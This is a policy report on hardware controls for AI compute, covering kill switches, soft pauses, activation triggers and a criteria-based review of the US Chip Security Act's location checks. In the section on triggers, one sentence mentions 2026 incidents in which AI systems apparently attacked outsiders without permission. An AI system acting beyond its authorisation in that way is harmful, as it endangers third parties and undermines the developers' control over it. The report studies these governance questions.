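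It could also stop the world's chips by accident. If each of the three bodies failed to sign in one week out of 100, because of a computer fault or a strike, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 79 per cent (1 – 0.99^156). If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent, but starting a pause would then take two bodies instead of one. Ansari found no prototype of similar schemes for the joint control of training runs, and listed how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem.

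The pause would also be too slow to stop an attack in progress, because a chip that has just received its signatures runs for another week. It would reach the 90 per cent target only once most of the world's AI hardware had the trusted chip. If computing power doubled every year and all new hardware included it, this would take three years and four months. Reaching 99 per cent would take twice as long. So although Buterin's scheme would be used only as a fallback, manufacturers would have to install it by default, years before anyone knew whether liability had failed.

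### Reasons to build early

Supporters of building hardware controls early point to harms that nobody can reverse. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on a sealed-processor design, argues that a large enough catastrophe could make later punishment pointless. It adds that developers will keep racing unless each is confident that no rival can secretly break the rules. A promise to add controls after the first violation wouldn't give them that confidence.

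This argument depends on the check the memo calls for, which even highly sophisticated tampering couldn't bypass without destroying the chip. The memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated the design as needing research. Until somebody builds such a chip, installing a weaker one might give governments false confidence.

The second reason is that a government can impose a common design only while few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments start building a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" before this opportunity disappears. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists several bottlenecks besides the manufacturer TSMC, such as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which only three firms make. But requiring off-switches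 would also encourage other countries to build their own supply chains, so acting early could make the opportunity disappear sooner.

The third reason is that an international agreement needs verification from its first day. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, states declare their existing chips when they join, and inspectors track every new chip from the factory. If the tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once. That search is already difficult. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. If computing power doubles every year, a government that waits two years to start tracking will have four times as much to trace.

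This is a good argument for tracking chips by default, but it doesn't support a default off-switch. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep every chip in a monitored building from the start. Their last resort is to cut the power to a whole building, which requires nothing built into the chip. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compare have no kill switches.

Chip functions could even be the milder option under a strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. Owners could keep using chips that could prove they were doing permitted work. But the draft also lists remote deactivation among its tools, so a country that accepted verification functions on its chips might have to accept remote deactivation too.

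### Why a government can't order the control in an emergency

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The table shows when a programme would have to start to be ready for an emergency in January of a given year.

| Emergency | Latest start if development is fast | Latest start if development is slow |
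|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mid-2022 | January 2020 |
| 2030 | Mid-2024 | January 2022 |
| 2033 | Mid-2027 | January 2025 |
| 2036 | Mid-2030 | January 2028 |

If a government waited to build the control until it received a warning a year before the emergency, the control would arrive four and a half to seven years too late. A control that requires new hardware therefore can't serve as a fallback unless it has already been built.

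The same arithmetic is a problem for people who expect the danger soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028. If governments had ordered new hardware when the paper appeared in September 2025, it would have come into wide use between March 2031 and September 2033. Buterin wrote in January 2025 about a danger that might be five years away, and hardware ordered that day would have come into wide use six months to three years too late. Starting early helps only if the emergency comes after the hardware is ready, and hardware ordered now would be ready in mid-2032 at the earliest. Some benefit would come sooner, because the four years are for wide deployment and a partial control might still be useful.

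In an emergency before then, governments would have to rely on faster measures, such as court orders, account closures by cloud providers, and cutting electricity to data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that firmware updates could add licensing to existing chips within a year, but they rate its tamper resistance as low. Many chips now in use also lack the firmware for it. Such a licence might restrain a company that fears fines, but a hostile state would probably remove it.

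### Building the function without activating it

One compromise is to put the function in chips now and activate it only if other measures fail. The FlexHEG design allows this. Its extra processor can check claims about a chip's work without restricting anything, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes rule enforcement as optional. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor could accept only updates that specified parties had approved. Governments could therefore agree on the hardware before agreeing on the rules it would enforce.

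A government can prepare to different degrees:

| Preparation | Delay before the control works | Burden in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A tested design that no chip contains yet | About four years | Public spending on research |
| A circuit in every new chip, without rules to enforce | Time to approve and install an update | Higher chip prices and another target for hackers |
| Licences that normally renew automatically | Until the current licence runs out | All of the above, plus dependence on whoever issues the licences |

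The first option is easy to justify because it shortens the delay by up to four years and places no restriction on chip owners. Even a strict supporter of the fallback argument could accept it. Anderljung and Hazell write that society should be willing to pay more for a well-targeted design when the harms are large.

The second option is technically weak because an owner who expects a shutdown can disconnect the chips and refuse the update. To prevent this, the chips have to stop when they don't receive permission, so they must receive it regularly long before any emergency. Buterin's weekly signatures work this way, as does the licensing system of Al Ramiah and colleagues, in which renewal could be automatic in normal times and an authority could refuse it when the risk is high. Both belong to the third option, and neither is really inactive, because the chips already depend on an outside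 signal.

A government therefore has to choose between a dormant switch that a determined owner can avoid and a reliable switch that isn't fully dormant. The avoidable switch may be good enough for large domestic companies, which have a lot to lose by defying an order. It is also easiest to accept in their case, but it adds least there because a government can usually stop those companies with a court order.

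### Whether a dormant switch is already a burden

Buterin thinks that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. Nvidia disagrees, and its 2025 statement gives several objections.

The strongest objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally protect a system with several layers, so that one flaw can't bring the whole system down. With a switch that controls every chip, one flaw could stop them all, even if no government has ever used the switch. Buterin's three signatures offer only limited protection. An attacker would have to forge all three to keep forbidden chips running, but could stop every chip by disabling one of the signing bodies.

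Nvidia also compares the switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Phone owners can lock a lost phone remotely, but the company points out that this feature is optional and the owner controls it. The car comparison explains why the burden starts before anyone uses the switch. The buyer has less control than the buyer of an ordinary car, and would probably pay less. The comparison fits a switch that can single out one owner much better than it fits the soft pause, which would be like a brake that can only stop every car at once. That limit should reassure drivers who worry that the dealer will target them, but not those who worry about a malfunction.

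Nvidia's warnings about *secret* back doors and controls that work without the user's knowledge are less relevant, because a law would make the switch public and FlexHEG's designers want to publish the design so that outsiders can inspect it. Publication would not solve the problem of trust, though. Chinese officials suspected a back door in Nvidia's H20 chip, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. A buyer who worries about a rumoured switch would worry more about one required by American law.

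Engineering choices can make a dormant function more dangerous. The FlexHEG memo suggests that a chip could contain nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, to destroy itself if someone tampered with it. In one version, only electrical power would keep the nanothermite from igniting, so a dead battery would destroy the chip even if nobody had given the order.

The financial burden might be modest. In the invented example, lawful use of the chips is worth $200 billion a year, so an accidental one-week stoppage would cost about $3.8 billion. If the annual chance of a stoppage was 1 per cent, the expected cost would be about $38 million a year. This estimate leaves out deaths in hospitals, lost foreign sales and the possibility that an enemy would save the attack for a war, which together probably outweigh the losses it includes.

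Even a dormant switch is a restriction, so it has to pass the proportionality test when manufacturers install it and again before anyone uses it. The test at installation should include the risk that a later government will use the switch for another purpose. A government that skips this test because the switch is off would be ignoring most of Nvidia's case against such switches.

### Positions taken in 2026

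In 2026, writers and officials moved towards tracking chips by default, but not towards disabling them. Ansari's advice to fund research before legislating is close to the first option in the table on preparation. Koopmanschap and Barten want monitoring from the moment a country joins an agreement, with shutdown as the last resort.

Nvidia changed its position on tracking. In 2025, it defended optional software, but in November 2026, under pressure from Congress, it announced that its location software would be compulsory for some overseas data centres. It also signalled that it might support government limits on chip exports, which The Standard calls a notable shift. Compulsory location software doesn't contradict the company's objection to kill switches, because reporting a chip's location doesn't let anyone stop the chip.

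Congress was also close to making location checks a default. Eastland reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Neither the act nor the defence bill had become law. Congressman Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would go much further, and he would have to explain why licensing can't wait until the location checks have been tried.

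### Evidence that should trigger activation

A government that keeps a control in reserve should decide in advance what would justify using it. Otherwise it will make the decision in a panic, or postpone it until the control is useless.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use training compute as the trigger. They argue that tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of, while compute is measurable before training starts. They would use ability tests to adjust the limit, lowering it when developers reach the same performance with less compute, and would keep a large safety margin. A compute trigger could work for refusing a licence to one training run. But a large training run shows only that somebody is building a large model, which is a poor reason to stop the world's chips.

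The draft treaty's council could disable chips if it couldn't verify that a country was complying. This puts the burden of proof on the chip's owner, which is the reverse of strict scrutiny. Two rivals might accept such a rule because each wants the other to be bound by it. The rule would be hard to defend in a domestic law, because a broken sensor or the regulator's own poor methods might be the reason it couldn't verify compliance.

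Buterin would act on signs that AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. The wording of the trigger matters, because "AI systems attack outsiders without permission" would have stopped hospitals and banks around the world over the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the developers handled by pausing their own work. A better trigger would also require that the developer was unable or unwilling to stop the system, and that a narrower measure, such as cutting power to one data centre, had failed or would come too late.

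The invented example roughly shows how strong the evidence for a soft pause should be. The pause would remove 90 to 99 per cent of $200 billion a year in lawful use for one or two years, costing $180 billion to $396 billion. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion and the pause would prevent it half the time, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster during that period is at least 3.6 per cent at the low end of that cost, or 7.9 per cent at the high end. The chance assumed in the example was 0.1 per cent a year, so general concern about AI wouldn't be enough. Officials would need specific evidence, such as independent tests showing that a model already in many hands could help amateurs start a pandemic. They would also need a reason to think that stopping chips would help, because a model that runs on a laptop would keep working during the pause.

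Milder controls require less evidence. If a trial with planted training runs showed that audits missed half of them, a government could reasonably activate a dormant meter, since a meter doesn't stop anyone's work and officials can switch it off if it finds no more than the audits do.

The rules also need to cover how a control ends. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute controls at least once a year, to check whether they are achieving their goals and still cover the right technologies. A review might not be enough to end a soft pause, because the chips restart only when all three bodies sign. One body could start the pause alone and then prolong it indefinitely, and the signature scheme doesn't enforce Buterin's limit of one or two years. Engineers could add a limit by making the chips run without signatures after a fixed time. Each chip would then need a clock that its owner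 couldn't set forward, and the FlexHEG memo lists a tamper-resistant clock among the parts still to be developed.

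## Criteria for regulators, applied to location checks on exported chips

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the US Commerce Department will have a year to write rules for checking where exported AI chips are. Officials can assess such a rule by working through the four questions of a proportionality test in order. They also need to know what evidence to produce before they impose it.

### Ten criteria

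| Criterion | Question it serves | Evidence the regulator should produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated threat | Aim | Who might do what harm, with what resources, and how much of it the control has to detect or prevent |
| 2. Tested mechanism | Suitability | A trial in which paid testers tried to cheat, with the rates of missed cheating and false alarms |
| 3. Alternatives compared | Necessity | The same trial for the best milder package, given the same time and money |
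| 4. Narrow scope | Balancing | A list of the products, places and owners covered, and an estimate of how many are harmless |
| 5. Minimal data | Balancing | Every item collected, with its purpose, who can see it and when officials delete it |
| 6. Security review | Balancing | A report by outside experts who attacked the design, and a plan for repairing flaws |
| 7. Cost estimate | Balancing | Costs to government, chipmakers and customers, including lost sales |
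| 8. Limits on new uses | Balancing | A legal ban on other uses, and engineering that makes them difficult |
| 9. Expiry or review date | Balancing | A date on which the control lapses or officials must justify it again, and a measure of success |
| 10. Route of appeal | Balancing | A named body that can correct mistakes, and a deadline for its decisions |

A control that fails any of the first three criteria should not go ahead, because privacy protections can't justify a measure that is ineffective or unnecessary. The other seven criteria affect the size of the burden. A regulator can sometimes accept a weakness in one of them if the benefit is large, and can often remove the weakness by redrafting the rule.

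### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails for compute controls of every kind:

1. **Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing.** The 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing for a training run of 10^26 operations, which would have cost at least $100 million at the time. No individual, university laboratory or start-up was operating on that scale. The paper warns that this line may blur if people learn to train models on many linked gaming cards.
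2. **Protect privacy.** Regulators should ask for as little information as possible, use secure channels and restrict who sees the answers. Future chips might send a regulator a single bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant", and nothing else.
3. **Use compute controls only where preventive measures are justified**, as with harms too large for anyone to compensate.
4. **Review the controls at least once a year.** A list of controlled chips can become too loose when new technology appears, or too strict when the same item is freely available elsewhere. The paper's model is an American law under which officials review the list of dangerous pathogens every two years.
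5. **Add substantive and procedural safeguards, in the statute if possible.** Substantive safeguards limit the kinds of control a regulator may impose, the information it may request and the companies it may cover. Procedural ones include public comment, protection for whistleblowers, judicial review and public reports.

These guardrails are the basis for the criteria on threat, scope, data, review, new uses and appeals, and for part of the security criterion. They don't include a tested mechanism, a comparison of alternatives or a full cost estimate, although Sastry and colleagues suggest pilot studies elsewhere in the paper. The researchers cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether seismographs could measure each other's nuclear explosions. The three additional criteria, the option of automatic expiry and the evidence requirements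 in the table are new to this report and draw on the legal tests and methods of balancing. No government has adopted the full list.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had changed this requirement to a choice of methods.

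Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, kept the choice when he offered the bill as an addition to the House defence bill in June. Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Any of these could qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
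- periodic statements from an American company or another trusted body that it can account for all the chips, if an American company keeps them under continuous, secure control
- location checks by signal delay, through a trusted landmark server
- another method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Only the signal check is clearly a hardware-level control, and under this text it cannot require physical changes to the chip. The act covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, but exempts ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. The "destinations of concern" are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

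| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date if enacted on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and start of the requirement | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Up to four years | 31 December 2030 |

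In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to this timetable, which is much slower than the 2025 version. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, assumes that industry pressure caused the delay. A year is long if the only task is to switch on existing software, but reasonable if Commerce uses the time to test that software against people trying to fool it.

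### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July, several sources said that a package of changes to the Senate defence bill would include the act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Later accounts differ. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate version already contained the act and two other bills on chip exports. On 23 November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) described the Senate's chip export ban as still a proposed amendment, and found nothing comparable in the bill the House had passed.

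The dispute mattered less after 3 December, when Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last leader to agree to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports that the bills had changed very little and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act was therefore likely to become law, but in early December negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted.

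The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule only "may" require this. Without that duty, a seller could keep quiet about a missing chip. The verdicts below apply to the June text.

### How signal delay locates a chip

A landmark server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the signal's speed, gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres.

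| Round trip | Limit in ordinary fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The speed of light in a vacuum is the safer limit to assume, because a smuggler could use a microwave link, on which signals travel almost that fast. A chip in its declared location will usually appear farther away than it is, because cables rarely run in a straight line and every router on the way adds a delay.

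Suppose a company exports chips to Singapore, about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore through fibre, or about 13 at the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China with some margin.

The test is much harder near China's border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres away, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds in fibre, or 0.9 milliseconds at the speed of light. Even a chip in the same city might miss that limit, because signing the reply also takes time. Commerce could require inspections there and rely on signals in Singapore, since the June text allows the mechanism to vary by region and company.

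### What a location check cannot establish

Delay can only make a chip appear farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by relaying the challenge to China and back. To fake the location, the smuggler has to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the landmark, which then answers for a chip that is somewhere else. Because the check locates the key, its value depends on how well the chip protects that key.

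The check also can't show who is using the chip or what it is doing, so it can't detect remote rental. The June text calls for Commerce to look for ways to verify whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but signal delay can be used to check only for diversion. Even then, it would miss a sale by the original buyer to another company in the same city.

A smuggled chip will probably not respond from China, because its new owner will disconnect it from the server. Investigators then have to decide whether a missing response indicates smuggling or a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million exported chips must respond weekly. Smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, none of which respond, and in any week 2 per cent of the rest also fail to respond because of repairs or network faults. Commerce would have 29,800 unresponsive chips on its list, only a third of them smuggled.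 If owners had a month to fix the fault and nine in ten honest owners did so, the list would shrink to 11,980 chips, of which five in six would be smuggled. The June text requires Commerce to allow "reasonable time" for repairs. That delay makes a missing response much stronger evidence of smuggling, although it also gives smugglers more time before investigators act.

Investigators would then know which chips had disappeared and who had bought them, but not where the chips were now. A location check is therefore more useful for exposing a dishonest buyer than for recovering the chips.

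### How much smuggling there is

The largest publicly known case began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle advanced AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* gives the value as billions of dollars, and the figure generally given is $2.5 billion. At $30,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 processors, more than enough to train a leading model. The real number would be lower, because part of a server's price covers its other components. The charges are also only allegations, and they don't establish how many of the chips reached China.

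Other evidence suggests the case is not unique. Asianet Newsable also describes a November 2025 indictment of three Chinese nationals accused of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each. That totals at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at the same price. Some of the chips reportedly went to military research institutes. A House committee on China has concluded that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, used restricted Nvidia chips.

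Much of this evidence comes from prosecutors and from politicians who want stricter controls. But the amounts are large, and the method is similar to the one in the Malaysian case that CNAS recounted. Nobody knows the full amount, and the known cases probably understate it because they include only what investigators found. They also can't show what share a location check would have caught.

### Other ways to catch smugglers

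Inspectors who compare serial numbers at the buyer's data centre with the export records don't have to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a random sample of 29 serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If one in 100 is missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The weakness of visits is that chips can be moved afterwards, as happened when the Malaysian smuggler shipped the chips to China after an inspection. Rehman rightly objects that the act calls for "periodic" audits without saying that they should be random or at short notice.

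The government could also spend more on enforcement. The US export control agency had a budget of about $190 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the value in the March case. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to. A $100 million fine would earn an employee $10 million to $30 million, which may tempt even a well-paid member of a smuggling ring. The act would also require the agency to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewards place almost no burden on honest chip owners, but they work only if an insider reports the scheme.

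Sellers can do more to find out who their customers are. In November 2026, Nvidia announced physical checks after delivery and a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A seller knows its market better than an official does and can refuse a suspicious order without going to court, but it earns money from every sale and so has a reason to accept the order. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Lau and colleagues describe as a major Nvidia customer, was already facing allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

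Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest substitute for a location mandate. It is free and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The overseas customers who must use it are "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

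The software still covers only 100,000 processors, about 0.6 per cent of the world's stock even if each equals an H100. The new duty applies only to Nvidia's neocloud customers, and TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. A smuggler who buys servers through a shell company would be affected only if that company counted as a neocloud.

Location checks and inspections work better together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 500 overseas data centres have diverted chips and that officials can inspect 50 sites a year. Random visits would find two of the 20 on average. If location checks first flagged 60 suspicious sites, including 16 of the 20, then 50 visits among those 60 would find about 13. In this example, the checks help a small number of inspectors choose which sites to visit. Tips from whistleblowers might do the same, so Commerce needs to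 compare inspections guided by tips alone with inspections guided by both tips and location signals.

### The sponsors, the chipmakers and China

Supporters argue that export controls are of little use if nobody can tell where the chips go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast says that America needs confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga says the bill extends good security practice and reflects advice from industry and the Trump administration. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, expects the bill to make export controls on advanced chips more effective. Its summary describes the mechanisms as a way to "detect and prevent" smuggling, but a location check only detects it, so prevention would depend on smugglers' fear of being caught.

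The Standard reports that the act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, but the chipmakers' main objection has been that the technology is untested. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires some of its own customers to run similar software. But running the software on honest customers' machines doesn't show that it works against smugglers. The industry is right that nobody has published a test against smugglers, which is a reason to run one before the rule takes effect.

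China's complaints are mostly about American chip policy in general. In November, a foreign ministry spokesman called espionage allegations involving Nvidia unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing, The Korea Times reports. He was not responding to the act. When China went to the World Trade Organization in 2022, it accused the United States of stretching national security to obstruct normal trade. Mast gave that complaint some support when he said it would be "nonsensical" to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" in AI, which covers commercial success as well as weapons. A rule with that aim would have trouble with the first question of a proportionality test. The June text has a narrower aim, to detect illegally diverted chips, and a regulator should hold the rule to that aim.

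### Verdicts on the ten criteria

| Criterion | The act as amended in June 2026 | The same act with remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated threat | Met | Met |
| 2. Tested mechanism | Partly met | Not met |
| 3. Alternatives compared | Partly met | Not met |
| 4. Narrow scope | Met | Partly met |
| 5. Minimal data | Partly met | Partly met |
| 6. Security review | Partly met | Not met |
| 7. Cost estimate | Partly met | Not met |
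| 8. Limits on new uses | Not met | Not met |
| 9. Expiry or review date | Partly met | Not met |
| 10. Route of appeal | Not met | Not met |

The stated threat, illegal diversion to an embargoed country, is specific enough to test, and the prosecutions show that it is real. Commerce should still say how much diversion it needs to catch, because "reliable verification" could mean catching half of the diverted chips or nearly all of them.

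**Tested mechanism.** The physics behind location checks is sound, and the software exists. The act limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so Commerce can't demand techniques that need years of research. No published trial shows how often smugglers could defeat the check. Commerce could run one during the first year by hiring testers to move chips and try to hide the move.

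**Alternatives compared.** The act meets this criterion better than its critics suggest, because it counts audits and company statements as mechanisms in their own right. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Germany could use either to account for its chips. But the act doesn't require Commerce to prefer the least restrictive method or to measure what each one adds. Requiring signal checks at that German site would probably fail the necessity test, while requiring them for a new company in Malaysia with no track record and a very large order would probably pass. Vendor software doesn't make such a rule unnecessary, because it binds only the customers a vendor chooses and doesn't cover other chipmakers' products.

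The exemptions narrow the scope by leaving out consumers and all domestic users, as the first guardrail recommends. Honest foreign data centres are still covered, including those in allied countries, but Commerce can give them milder duties. It must also keep updating the product list so that it includes only data-centre equipment.

**Minimal data.** A signal check needs only a chip's identity, a reply and a time. The June text doesn't contain the phrase "workload verification methods", so ITI's fear about them has no basis there. But Commerce may also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, with no date for deleting old entries. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Verifying a treaty is a new purpose, which Congress should approve separately. To catch smugglers, Commerce could leave routine replies with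 a certified third party and ask for names only when a chip goes missing.

**Security review.** Commerce must consult security experts before it writes the first rule. But it doesn't have to study whether a mechanism introduces new vulnerabilities until its assessment of stronger mechanisms, due a year after the first ones take effect. That study should happen before the first mechanisms take effect. An independent attack on the landmark servers and the chip's firmware could easily fit into the first year.

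**Cost estimate.** The first report to Congress must analyse costs and recommend cost-effective mechanisms. IAPS estimates that running the signal check for several years would cost $1 million, or about $1 a chip if it covers a million chips. Audits cost more, and lost sales could cost far more than either. Commerce would have to assess foreign competition every year, but the act doesn't require it to estimate the sales lost because of the checks.

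**Limits on new uses.** This is the act's most serious gap. Commerce would have to study methods for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and could then require the ones it found appropriate. A remote off-switch fits that description. The act's clause on kill switches doesn't forbid one, nor does it forbid geofencing, in which a chip stops working outside an approved area. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence: "No mechanism required under this section may stop, slow or restrict the operation of a chip."

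**Expiry or review date.** The requirement has no expiry date. Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms four times, from the second year to the fifth, but would not assess whether to keep the checks. It could waive the requirement only if it found that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with foreign chips outside the rules. It would need all three findings, so it could not waive the requirement just because the checks were ineffective. A five-year expiry date would make Congress review the results before renewing the requirement.

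**Route of appeal.** The public could comment on the proposed rule, and a company accused of breaking it would get the hearing that export law provides before a civil penalty. But the act adopts the provision that exempts export decisions from ordinary judicial review. It also provides no recourse for a Malaysian data centre that loses its next shipment because a network fault made its chips look stolen. Commerce could create a quick procedure in which the owner invites an inspector to count the chips and gets a decision within, say, 14 days.

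On this evidence, Congress can justify requiring location checks for high-risk exports if Commerce tests them before the requirement takes effect. The final text should keep the milder options for low-risk buyers. Commerce can fix most of the weaknesses in its regulations, but a later official could undo those changes. Only Congress can reliably prevent the act from becoming the legal basis for an off-switch.

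### If the mandate added remote disabling

The one advantage of remote disabling over a location check is that a working switch would make a smuggled chip worthless, which would remove the reason to smuggle it. Investigators can rarely recover a chip once it is in China, and none of the milder methods stops its new owner from using it. Remote disabling might therefore pass the necessity test on a strict reading.

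An off-switch would still make six of the verdicts worse. No working version exists to test, and the Commerce Department would have nothing to compare one with until location checks had run for a few years. If most smugglers gave up once checks and inspections became routine, an off-switch would add very little.

A switch that disabled chips would formally have the same scope as a location check, but it would burden harmless owners far more. In the invented example, 1,980 chips with honest owners still had not responded after a month. Under a location check, those owners would face some paperwork and perhaps a visit. A switch that automatically disabled unresponsive chips would shut down about $59 million of legitimate equipment and whatever customers were running on it. Commerce could reduce the damage by disabling only chips that an inspector had confirmed missing, but smugglers would keep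 those chips offline to avoid the shutdown command. To prevent this, every chip abroad, including those with honest owners, would need regular licence renewals to keep working.

The security review would then have to show that nobody could steal the keys or block the renewals, a much higher standard than a location check has to meet. The cost estimate would have to include shutdowns caused by mistake or by an enemy, and sales lost to chips without a shutdown switch. An open-ended power to shut down other countries' data centres would also need a fixed expiry date, because improving the mechanism every year would not limit that power.

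With a switch that can shut chips down, the verdicts on the threat and on data would stay the same, since the aim is still to keep chips from an embargoed country and a switch needs little more information than a location check. The act already fails on new uses and appeals, but both failures would matter more. An owner would need a hearing before a data centre is shut down, whereas an owner wrongly suspected of losing a chip can invite an inspector afterwards.
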